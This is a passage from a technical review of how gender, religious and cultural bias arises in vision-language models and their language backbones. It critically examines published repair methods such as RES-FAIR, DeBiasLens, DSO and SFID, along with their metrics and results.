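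The questions covered 44 occupations and other descriptions from a collection called PAIRS and 126 occupations from SocialCounterfactuals. Each question appeared without a picture, with a picture of a man, with a picture of a woman, and with both. The fairness score was the share of answers that treated the groups as equal. On the gender questions from PAIRS, LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 77% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 75%.

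Showing LLaVA-NeXT-13B a picture of only a man or only a woman made it much more likely to choose that gender. This could be bias, but the model may also have answered as if the question were about the person in the picture.

Lan and colleagues then measured fairness in each of the last ten layers. It fluctuated, peaked before the last layer and dropped suddenly in the last one. They describe this as fairness peaking in intermediate layers and eroding towards the output. But the curves cover only the last ten layers, so they can't show whether fairness is higher there than in the middle of the model.

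The drop occurred both with pictures and with text alone, so it doesn't depend on the image encoder. It may partly reflect the difficulty of reading an answer before the model has finished computing it, as with the logit lens. An intermediate layer might favour "Both" because it already represents fairness, or because the model has not yet settled on an answer.

### Repairing late layers with RES-FAIR

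Lan and colleagues used these findings to build RES-FAIR, a repair that changes a model's activations while it runs, without further training. In each of the last ten layers, they took the activations that enter the layer and those that leave its attention step. They sent each set through the final layer to see whether it produced a fair or a biased answer. They then averaged the activations in each category to get a fair direction *f* and a biased direction *b*.

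The method first removes the part of an activation vector *v* that lies along the biased direction:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

It then strengthens the fair direction. The published equation for this step is:

$$v_{\text{new}}=\lambda_2\,P_f(\lambda_1 v')$$

*P* with the subscript *f* projects a vector onto the fair direction, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, both set to 0.2. The equation is probably missing a term that keeps the rest of the vector, because as written it would turn every activation vector into a multiple of *f* and erase the information about the question and the picture. It would also reduce the vector to zero if either weight were zero, yet Lan and colleagues report that models still wrote words such as "fair" and "equality" with a weight of zero.

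To measure bias in the model's confidence, they compared the probabilities of the two genders with an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{a}p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{0.5}$$

It is zero if "male" and "female" are equally likely. A 74% to 26% split gives about 0.12, and a 62% to 38% split gives about 0.03.

The table shows the results for gender on PAIRS, together with accuracy on VQA 2.0, a general test of questions about pictures:

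| Model | Fair answers | KL divergence | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55% → 68% | 0.235 → 0.221 | 77.9% → 77.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77% → 84% | 0.201 → 0.096 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% → 82% | 0.229 → 0.169 | 78.6% → 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75% → 86% | 0.116 → 0.027 | 80.1% → 80.0% |

RES-FAIR made every model's answers fairer, with little effect on general accuracy. It also did better than the researchers' training-based alternative, which raised the fairness score of Qwen2.5-VL-32B to 80%. The researchers calculated the directions on SocialCounterfactuals and tested them on PAIRS, and vice versa, so the improvement isn't limited to the occupations used to find the directions.

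However, both collections used the same kinds of question and the same list of answers. The fair direction may therefore represent words such as "equal" more than an unbiased view of occupations. With lower weights, Qwen2.5-VL-32B produced "Fair fair", which suggests that the direction promotes such words.

Lan and colleagues tested whether the models had simply learned to say that everything is equal, using 20 questions about average differences between men and women, such as which gender has more muscle mass. RES-FAIR changed the number of correct answers by at most one in each model, which makes that explanation less likely, though the test is small. A better test of stereotypes would use RES-FAIR when a model identifies female doctors in photographs, where the fair answer is "doctor", not "equal".

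### Encoded and expressed bias without pictures

A language model's answers can become less biased while the associations in its activations remain. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, tested this in three text-only models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave each model sentences without a stated gender, such as "My friend is a nurse", and let it continue the text. For each occupation *e*, they counted the continuations that described the person as female (*F*), male (*M*) or neither (*N*):

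$$b(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

The researchers generated 60 continuations per occupation. Llama's score of −0.90 for electricians means that 54 more continuations described a man than a woman. To measure encoded bias, the researchers measured how far the activations at the last position of the same sentences pointed in a female or male direction.

In the original model, occupations with more female activations also had more female continuations, and this relationship was strong from the earliest layers. Earlier studies had found only weak correlations between internal and expressed bias, but they often measured the two on different texts.

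Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias. Llama's score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. Its encoded associations weakened too, but the differences between occupations remained larger than those along random directions. The fine-tuned model's activations still predicted which occupations the original model had described as more female.

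To test whether the model uses these associations, the researchers removed the gender direction from all layers of the original Llama. Their measure of how much the continuations differed between occupations fell from 0.44 to 0.08, which shows that the direction is necessary for the model to produce gendered text about occupations. But removing it may also make it harder for the model to write "he" or "she" at all, so the fall doesn't prove that the direction contains the stereotypes themselves.

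The bias returned when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to describe people as someone in the 1950s would have, reflecting the gender roles of that time. They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning had suppressed the bias without removing it. However, the instruction explicitly asks for stereotypes, and a model can contain information about the gender roles of the 1950s without applying those roles to people today.

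The test with stories is more convincing because it contains no such instruction. Fine-tuning reduced the bias in short reading texts for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not reduce it in bedtime stories, so a model that seems repaired in one kind of task can still show biased associations in another.

These results appear to conflict with those of Marin-Llobet and colleagues, who found female associations inside the models but mostly male answers. One reason may be that they measured visual tokens, while Bouchouchi and colleagues measured the position from which the model writes its next word.

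The two studies also compare different things. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether encoded and expressed bias rank occupations in the same order, not whether most answers were female. In the experiment with faceless workers, Qwen2-VL chose "female" for 88% of makeup artists, 67% of nurses, 15% of florists and no firefighters, so occupation still strongly influenced its answers. A general preference for "male" could make most answers about florists male without changing the order of the occupations.

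## Does the language backbone bring associations of its own?

Language backbones contain demographic associations before anyone connects them to an image encoder. The most direct way to test how a backbone affects an LMM's bias is to compare two LMMs built with the same image encoder and training procedure but different backbones. Researchers have done this for cultural bias, and the backbone made a clear difference. That experiment did not measure stereotypes about gender, race or age, and the evidence on those comes from weaker comparisons.

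### Associations before the first picture

When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave LMMs only the names of occupations, associations with women grew stronger towards the late layers. But the models' language backbones had already been through multimodal training, so text-only models are a cleaner test of what a backbone learns from text.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, searched the feed-forward blocks of three small text-only models for neurons that react to demographic words. They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts that differ only in such a word, for example "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". Each neuron *i* in layer *l* gets a score for each category, such as gender or religion:

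$$\mathrm{BiasScore}_{i,l}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left|\mu\!\left(a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}\right)-\mu\!\left(a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}\right)\right|$$

*P* is the set of prompt pairs for the category, *a* stands for the neuron's activations under the two versions of a prompt, and μ averages them over the words. If a neuron's averages differ by 0.3 in one pair and 0.1 in another, its score is 0.2.

In all three models, the final layer had the highest average score for every category. This doesn't establish that stereotypes are concentrated there, because the score is an absolute difference, and a layer with larger activations can score higher for that reason alone. A neuron that only responds to whether the text mentions a man or a woman would also get a high score.

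To find out whether the neurons affect bias, Martra and colleagues set up to 40 of them to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Some of these questions are ambiguous, because the text doesn't contain the answer. Others are clear. A positive score means that the model's answers lean towards the stereotype. These are the results for religion:

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
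|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Both unmodified models leaned towards religious stereotypes, so a backbone can learn such associations without pictures. Zeroing neurons had erratic effects. Martra and colleagues attribute this to their score, which ignores the direction of a neuron's reaction, so each set mixes neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that weaken it. They also didn't zero random neurons for comparison, so the changes may not be specific to the ones they chose.

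They conclude that each demographic category has its own separable circuit, but their figures suggest more overlap. In the two Llama models, any two categories share 20 to 32% of their combined top neurons, so each category shares about 34 to 49% of its own top neurons with any one other category.

The language of the question also matters. On a Spanish version of BBQ, Llama-3.2-1B scored −3.24% on ambiguous questions about religion, so its answers leaned slightly against the stereotypes. Although the Spanish questions are not exact translations, a backbone's bias score measured in one language may not apply to an LMM that people use in another.

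### An LMM and its own backbone

Associations found in text-only models may not affect answers about pictures. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) compared five open LMMs with the language models inside them.

The researchers used 171,000 generated pictures, arranged in sets that each show one occupation in a similar scene, with people who differ in two attributes, such as gender and body type. The LMMs had to give five keywords for each person's characteristics. The backbones received a written description instead of a picture, beginning "You are looking at a picture of a", followed by the person's attributes and occupation.

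An automatic classifier called Perspective rated each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. The bias score for a set, MaxToxicity, is the highest rating minus the lowest. If the answer about an obese man is rated 0.45, the answer about a skinny woman 0.05, and the others fall in between, the score is 0.40.

Each LMM's scores correlated with those of its backbone, with *r* ranging from 0.50 for LLaVA-Gemma to 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the 90th-percentile score, which one set in ten exceeds, for sets that vary gender and physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). Each backbone's score is the LMM's score minus the difference that Howard and colleagues report.

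| LMM | Backbone with description | LMM with picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.26 | 0.40 | +0.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.42 | +0.13 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.29 | 0.33 | +0.04 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP have the same backbone score here and in the sets that vary other attributes, apparently because both use the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. But LLaVA scores clearly higher with pictures. The original backbone is therefore unlikely to explain this difference, which must come mainly from the image encoder, the connector or the multimodal training.

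Howard and colleagues suggest that training an LMM generally increases toxicity beyond the level of its backbone, and that reducing bias in the language model first could help. But they compared LMMs that received pictures with original backbones that received written descriptions, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the picture. Srinivasan and Bisk found that training on captioned pictures had shifted VL-BERT's associations even when it received no picture. Giving the finished LMMs the same written descriptions would show whether training had a similar effect on them.

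The correlations are also weaker evidence of inherited stereotypes than they seem. MaxToxicity doesn't record which person received the most toxic answer, so an LMM and its backbone could have identical scores while disparaging different groups. In the highest-scoring sets in the table's category, obese people received the most toxic answer 60 to 80% of the time, although they appear in only two of the ten pictures per set. Some of this may be because Perspective can rate words such as "fat" as toxic even when the model is only describing the person's body.

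### Changing only the backbone

Kavuri and colleagues found that retraining PaliGemma2's language side worked better than retraining its image side, but retraining can correct problems unrelated to stereotypes. Swapping the language backbone avoids this problem by comparing complete models that had the same training.

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) first tested existing LMMs and found that over 90% did better on Western than on East Asian examples. One of the least biased was mBLIP, which has a multilingual backbone. That doesn't prove the backbone was responsible, because released models also differ in size, training data, image resolution and tuning.

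The researchers therefore trained their own models with LLaVA's procedure, starting each from the same CLIP image encoder. One backbone was Llama2, trained mostly on English text, and the other was Baichuan2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Both had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words). For each backbone, they built one LMM with English training captions and instructions, one with Chinese translations, and one with half of each.

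They measured bias as a ratio:

$$\mathrm{bias}=\frac{\text{score on Western examples}}{\text{score on East Asian examples}}$$

In one test, the models answered questions about photographs from different countries. In another, they named the emotion a work of art evokes, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators. The table shows the significant differences between the two backbones, for models trained in the same language as the prompt. A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 2 means the model does twice as well on the Western examples.

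| Test | Prompt | Llama2 | Baichuan2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, English- and Chinese-speaking countries | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Questions, wider regions | Chinese | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| Art, all works | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Art, opposite emotions | Chinese | 2.47 | 1.23 |
| Art, all works | English | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Art, opposite emotions | English | 3.45 | 2.71 |

In the "opposite emotions" works, one group of annotators chose a positive emotion and the other a negative one. Both groups judged the same pictures, so CLIP's ability to recognize Western pictures can't explain why a model agrees more with the English speakers.

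The models trained in both languages give even clearer evidence. When Llama2 was the backbone, the ratio for all works of art was 2.65 with English prompts and 1.40 with Chinese ones. In LLaVA's design, neither the image encoder nor the connector receives the prompt, so each picture produced the same visual tokens in both languages. The difference must therefore have come from the language backbone.

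Ananthram and colleagues attribute the results of the swap to the mix of languages in the backbone's training text. That is plausible, but Llama2 and Baichuan2 come from different developers and differ in other ways, including their tuning as chat models. The swap shows that the choice of backbone matters, but it is weaker evidence that the language mix is the reason.

For photographs, a ratio above 1 may partly reflect easier Western questions, because many of them came from a different collection than the East Asian ones. A lower ratio also doesn't always mean better performance on East Asian examples. A model that scores 60% on Western examples and 40% on East Asian ones has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio falls to 1.2 if the East Asian score rises to 50%, but also if the Western score drops to 48%.

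A gap in performance between cultures differs from a stereotyped association. One test question requires the model to identify a picture of youtiao, a Chinese fried dough. If the model can't answer, it lacks knowledge that more Chinese text could supply. But a model that labels a female doctor as a nurse has learned to link women with nursing and applies that link where it doesn't fit. More varied text might weaken the link, leave it unchanged or add new stereotypes. The art test comes closer to measuring associations because it concerns the emotions people connect with a picture, but it doesn't measure beliefs about a group of people.

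### Released models with related parts

The closest evidence on gender stereotypes comes from released models. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* also asked its 22 LMMs about pictured people's suitability for 40 occupations, and counted the occupations for which the answers differed significantly between men and women.

Within the LLaVA-1.6 family, the share was 80% for the model built on Hermes-34B and 72% for the one built on Mistral-7B. The two versions built on Vicuna were among the least biased of the 22 models, which the paper describes as a likely effect of the language model. The LLaVA-1.6 models all started with the same kind of CLIP encoder, but LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) normally updates the encoder during training, so the finished encoders are not identical.

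Mistral-7B doesn't always produce a high score. BakLLaVA, another model in the study, also uses it but follows the older LLaVA-1.5 design, and showed a significant difference for fewer than 40% of occupations. Tuning can evidently matter as well as the choice of backbone. LLaVA-RLHF-13B, a version of LLaVA-1.5 with additional training on human feedback, showed a significant difference for 53% of occupations, while the other LLaVA-1.5 models were below 40%.

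The ranking also depends on the questions, so a single score for a backbone would miss this variation. BakLLaVA had one of the lowest shares of significant differences for occupations but tied for the highest on personality traits, at 95%.

Another drawback of counting significant differences is that the count doesn't measure their size. If a model's answers vary little from picture to picture, even tiny gaps can be significant, so it can have a higher count than a model with larger gaps but more erratic answers.

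When the models did show occupational bias, it usually matched the US labour market. They associated carpentry with men and hairdressing with women, and in 2023 women made up 3.1% of US carpenters and 92.1% of hairdressers. This pattern doesn't show where the bias came from, because ordinary text and captioned photographs both reflect who does these jobs.

### Answering without looking

A backbone's associations have more influence if the model neglects the picture. *Language Bias in LVLMs* studies this tendency, which is separate from prejudice against a group. It tracks how two probabilities change while an LMM learns to follow instructions:

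$$\mathcal R=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,v)},\qquad
\mathcal B=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *v* the picture and *y* the answer in the training data. The subscript "ref" marks the model before this stage of training, and θ marks the current model. *R* measures how much more probable the answer has become when the model is given the picture. *B*, which the paper defines as language bias, measures the same change when the model is not given the picture.

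In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *R* and *B* rose almost equally, which shows that training didn't make the picture more useful, relative to the text, than it already was. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the text drives the improvement, but a model can still use the picture when the gains are equal. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4 without the picture, and from 0.2 to 0.8 with it. Both log probabilities rise by log 4, yet the picture doubles the probability both before and after training.

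*B* also grew almost as usual when the researchers froze LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder, although accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 56.1% to 54.5%. They conclude that language bias comes mainly from the training objective, not from the encoder's ability to change.

This result is less informative about the encoder than it may appear. The model computes both probabilities in *B* without a picture, so the encoder can affect *B* only through what the backbone learns during training.

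The paper's fix for language bias is a penalty on the size of *B* during training, which reduced the number of errors in 100 picture descriptions from 155 to 121. Comparing the gender gap in models trained with and without this penalty would show whether using the picture too little makes a backbone's stereotypes more likely to appear in the answer.

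## Is it enough to repair one component?

Repairing one component can cut a model's measured bias by half, but none of the published repairs eliminates it, and the best component to repair differs between models. Repairing two components isn't always better than repairing one. One method worked less well when applied to both of CLIP's encoders than when applied only to the encoder where it worked better. In LMMs, repairing the image encoder changes the written answer, though sometimes only slightly, and repairing the language model can compensate for an association without removing it from the visual tokens.

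### Turning off "social neurons"

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, introduced DeBiasLens, which can repair CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder or both. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and ideally each neuron responds to one recognizable feature, such as a beard. The method works as follows:

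1. Train an autoencoder on vectors from the encoder's last layer. For images, An and colleagues used 86,744 photographs of faces from a collection called FairFace, and for text, about 12,000 captions from COCO. This step needs no demographic labels.
2. Use labelled examples to find the neurons for each group. A neuron qualifies for women if it is active for at least 90% of the women but not for 90% of the men.
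3. Choose the qualifying neuron with the highest average activation in each group, and set it to zero.
4. Reconstruct the vector and mix the result, *v̂*, with the original vector *v*:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

An and colleagues usually set α to 0.6, so 40% of the mixture is the original vector.

The selection rule is so loose that a neuron active for 91% of women and 89% of men would qualify as a "female" neuron, although it barely distinguishes the two groups.

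### Measuring search results with Max Skew

To test the repairs, An and colleagues searched about 10,000 other FairFace photographs, half of them of women, with gender-neutral descriptions such as "A photo of a CEO". They measured the imbalance in the first 1,000 results with Max Skew. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, give the formula:

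$$\mathrm{MaxSkew}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_a\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{a,t}}{p_a}$$

*T* is the set of descriptions, *pₐ* is group *a*'s share of the whole collection, and *p̂* is its share of the results for description *t*. If the collection has equal numbers of men and women, and 700 of 1,000 results show men, the score for that description is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.336. An and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, giving 33.6. With two groups of equal size, the highest possible score is 69.3, and even a random selection of 1,000 faces would score about 2.

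Max Skew doesn't depend on which group is overrepresented. A model that returns 70% men for every occupation gets the same score as one that returns 70% men for engineers and 70% women for nurses. A lower score means more balanced results, but it doesn't show whether the model lost a stereotype or a general skew toward one gender.

The table shows the results for two kinds of description and two sizes of CLIP:

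| Repaired encoder | ViT-B/16, occupations | ViT-B/16, activities | ViT-L/14@336, occupations | ViT-L/14@336, activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 19.8 | 31.5 | 23.2 |
| Image | 21.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Text | 16.2 | 14.2 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Both | 19.4 | 18.0 | 25.1 | 19.9 |

For occupations, repairing the text encoder worked best in the smaller model, ViT-B/16, where it reduced the overrepresented gender's share of the results from about 70% to 59%. In the larger model, ViT-L/14@336, repairing the image encoder worked best. A developer who tested only the smaller model and applied the conclusion to the larger one would have repaired the wrong encoder.

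An and colleagues suggest that repairing the image encoder works better in models that process images at a higher resolution. Two models are not enough to establish this, especially since they also differ in size. The text and image autoencoders were trained on different data, so the comparison may partly reflect how good each autoencoder is.

### Why two repairs can be worse than one

In both models, repairing both encoders did worse than the better of the two single repairs for occupations, activities, adjectives and stereotypes. Some of these differences may be unreliable, because An and colleagues report three different scores (21.9, 18.8 and 16.7) for the unmodified ViT-B/16 on what appear to be the same adjectives. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why repairing both did worse in all eight comparisons.

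The way CLIP compares vectors helps to explain why a second repair can add so little. Suppose that the first coordinate of every vector represents gender, with a value of 0.2 for a photograph and 0.3 for the word "nurse". This coordinate adds 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, to their dot product. Setting it to zero in either vector removes the whole 0.06, and setting it to zero in both removes no more. In general, if the matrix *P* removes one direction from a vector, then:

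$$(Pv)\cdot(Pt)=v\cdot(Pt)$$

The second repair therefore has nothing left to remove, apart from a small effect on the vectors' lengths. DeBiasLens makes more complicated changes than *P* does, but the same principle suggests that a second repair can add distortion without removing much more bias.

This argument assumes that both encoders represent gender along the same direction. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) reports that the two encoders' biases differ considerably. In embedding association tests, CLIP's image encoder significantly linked men with careers and women with family. The text encoder's significant associations concerned race and science, and it linked women with science, the reverse of the usual stereotype.

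Zhang and colleagues argue that repairing only one encoder makes images and texts match less well, because one vector still contains information that the other has lost. They call the resulting loss of accuracy "over-debiasing". An earlier method, CLIP-clip, finds the coordinates of image vectors that reveal most about gender and deletes the same coordinates from text vectors. Zhang and colleagues criticize this approach because a coordinate that carries gender information in one encoder may carry little in the other. Their method first trains a module to make the two encoders' biases comparable, then subtracts the biases from both.

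### Which neurons did the work?

DeBiasLens reduces gender skew, but turning off the gender neurons may not be the main reason. As a control, An and colleagues turned off random neurons in ViT-B/16's image autoencoder:

| Neurons turned off | Gender skew, α = 0.6 | Gender skew, α = 1 | Age skew, α = 1 | Race skew, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.1 | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 13.9 | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
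| Age | 13.8 | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 14.0 | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

Turning off the age and race neurons clearly affects the corresponding biases. For gender, turning off the targeted neurons gives bias scores only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than turning off random ones, although An and colleagues conclude that targeting consistently gives significantly lower scores. Nearly all the improvement in gender skew must therefore come from replacing part of the vector with a reconstruction, which loses detail whichever neurons are off.

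### Does an encoder repair reach the written answer?

An and colleagues also placed DeBiasLens in the image encoders of two LMMs, including LLaVA-1.5, which uses the ViT-L/14@336 encoder. They left the connectors and language models unchanged. They asked the models the yes/no questions from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases* and counted how many questions got significantly different answers for pictures of men and pictures of women. MME is a general test of perception and reasoning.

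| Strength of repair (α) | Occupations | Traits | Skills | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 70% | 71% | 1,440 |
| 0.6 | 32.5% | 55% | 62% | 1,454 |
| 1 | 22.5% | 55% | 29% | 1,152 |

At the usual strength of 0.6, the share of occupations with a significant difference fell by 2.5 percentage points, which is one occupation out of 40. The same kind of repair to the same encoder had reduced the skew in CLIP's search results for occupations by about a third. One possible reason for the smaller effect in LLaVA is that its language backbone has its own associations between gender and occupations, which the repair doesn't change. The gap could also arise because LLaVA uses patch vectors while CLIP's search uses a single summary vector, or because a count of significant differences can miss changes in their size.

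The full-strength repair had a larger effect on occupations and skills, but it also lowered the MME score by 20%. A model that uses less of the information in an image may answer more erratically, which would make fewer differences between men and women statistically significant.

An and colleagues report that DeBiasLens reduced the share of significantly different answers from the other LMM, InternVL2-8B, by 40 to 50%, with a small loss of general accuracy. They also used SB-Bench, where the correct answer to ambiguous questions is "cannot be determined". Turning off the gender neurons raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age.

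Turning off the age neurons instead had almost exactly the same effect, with 86.6% on gender and 47.5% on age. The repair therefore seems to make InternVL2 more cautious in general rather than remove one association.

These experiments show that changing the encoder can change an LMM's answers, but not that the associations came from the encoder.

### Do sensitive layers make good targets?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the layers most sensitive to a fact were not necessarily the best places to edit it. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* tested whether the same is true of gender bias. The researchers took six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time, multiplied some of each layer's feed-forward weights by a factor between 0.5 and 0.9, and measured the change in a bias score on 1,000 FACET photographs. The sensitivity values come from their activation-replacement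 experiment, and the changes in bias score are for a factor of 0.7.

| Layer | Sensitivity | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 0 | −0.038 | +0.043 |
| Language, 16 | −0.069 | +0.003 |
| Language, 31 | −0.076 | +0.182 |
| Image, 0 | −0.039 | +0.183 |
| Image, 15 | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Image, 23 | −0.040 | +0.161 |

Language layer 16 had the second-highest sensitivity, but weakening it barely changed the score. The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 between a layer's sensitivity and the change in score from weakening it. The rounded values in the table give 0.18. Because the sensitivities are negative, a positive correlation means that weakening the more sensitive layers tended to change the score slightly less. With only six layers, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

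The changes are hard to interpret. The score is the average probability of answering "yes" to a question that names the wrong gender, and the change is the score afterwards minus the score before. A positive change should therefore mean more wrong answers, yet the paper counts it as a reduction in bias.

The result for image layer 23 is also suspicious, because the score changed by 0.161 whether the weights were multiplied by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The paper suggests that the intervention may not have reached this layer, but in that case the score should not have changed at all.

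The researchers warn that weakening the image encoder may have damaged the model's vision, and that this damage may be mistaken for fairness. They didn't measure general accuracy, so they can't rule this out. The experiment is good evidence against choosing a layer for repair by sensitivity alone, but it doesn't show that the image layers are better targets.

### Repairs inside the language model

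Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) changes only the language backbone and, like RES-FAIR, adjusts activations while the model runs. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) designed DSO for questions such as "Who is the doctor?" about two people of different genders. In ambiguous pairs, both people have the same occupation, so a fair model should choose each gender equally often. In clear pairs, only one person has the occupation.

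For each occupation *o*, the gap Δ(*o*) is the share of stereotypical choices minus the share of choices that contradict the stereotype. The bias score is the average size of this gap:

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}|\Delta(o)|$$

If a model chooses the man as the doctor in 63 of 100 pairs, the gap for doctors is 26 percentage points.

DSO adjusts the outputs *h* of the backbone's normalization layers, which rescale activations between the other parts of the network:

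$$\hat h=h+\lambda\,(a\odot h+b)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and λ sets the strength. Reinforcement learning on 600 ambiguous pairs finds the vectors *a* and *b*. The model gets a reward of −1 if it chooses the gender it currently prefers for that occupation, and +1 otherwise. In the doctor example, the average reward is 0.37 − 0.63, or −0.26, so raising the reward means narrowing the gap.

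The table shows results for three of the five LMMs tested. MMMU is a test of university-level questions about images.

| Model | λ | Bias | Accuracy on clear pairs | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 25.8% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2 | 15.4% | 95.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 8.7% | 80.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 26.5% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 15.0% | 95.4% | 47.3% |
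| Llama-3.2-11B | 0 | 30.2% | 94.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.4 | 24.6% | 94.2% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1 | 23.4% | 88.0% | 36.6% |

In Gemma-3-12B, DSO removed over 40% of the bias without reducing accuracy. In Llama-3.2-11B, even the strongest setting removed less than a quarter. *DSO*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, reports in its supplement that the repair also works when questions are worded differently than in training.

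Interpreting these scores requires knowing the accuracy on clear pairs. A model that always chose the person on the left would have almost no gender gap, because the order of the two people is random, but it would get only about half of the clear pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's very low bias at full strength may therefore be partly because it recognizes occupations less well.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy the repair can cost, based on the KL divergence between the original and the repaired model. For a score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the limit is:

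$$|\text{change in accuracy}|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

At a divergence of 2 or more, the guarantee allows accuracy to change by 100 percentage points, so it places no real limit on the change. The researchers report divergences of up to 64 in the supplement and say they didn't enforce a limit during training. In practice, developers have to control the loss of accuracy by testing different values of λ.

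The other main way to repair a backbone is to remove a direction associated with a protected attribute, such as race or age, from its activations. One of the two methods in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* takes the difference between the average activations for inputs that lead the model to mention the attribute and those for ordinary inputs, then removes that direction from every layer of the language model. Earlier, *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (2024) found a direction using generated pictures and removed it when LLaVA-1.5 answered questions about COCO photographs.

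The first of these papers mainly measures how often a model mentions an attribute. This is useful for evaluating an assistant that comments on people's race or body type when nobody asked. Asking LLaVA-1.5 to explain and correct its own bias increased mentions of race in one test from 790 to 2,627. But a model can stop mentioning gender and still call a female doctor a nurse, so fewer mentions are not evidence of fewer stereotypes.

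### Repairs that cover both modalities

Jung and colleagues developed Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), which works on image and text encoders and on decoders, which produce captions or pictures. They argue that a repair limited to text can't correct bias that arises in an image encoder or a decoder.

SFID trains a random forest classifier to predict gender from a component's vectors and picks the 50 coordinates that help the prediction most. It then replaces them with their average values in examples whose gender was hard for the classifier to predict. The vectors keep their length and stay within the range the next component normally receives. In XVLM, another dual encoder, replacing these coordinates with random noise lowered accuracy on FACET occupations from 55.7% to 42.9%, while replacing them with the averages lowered it only to 53.7%.

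In CLIP's ViT-B/32, SFID reduced Max Skew for the first 100 search results from 17.2 to 7.4, on the scale An and colleagues use. The average gap between men and women in how often CLIP gives the correct occupation fell much less, from 11.6 to 10.2 percentage points, and accuracy stayed at about 52%. In the captioning model CLIP-CAP, a combined measure of gender errors fell from 3.24 to 3.12, well within the margin of error, and caption quality dropped from 34.6 to 32.1.

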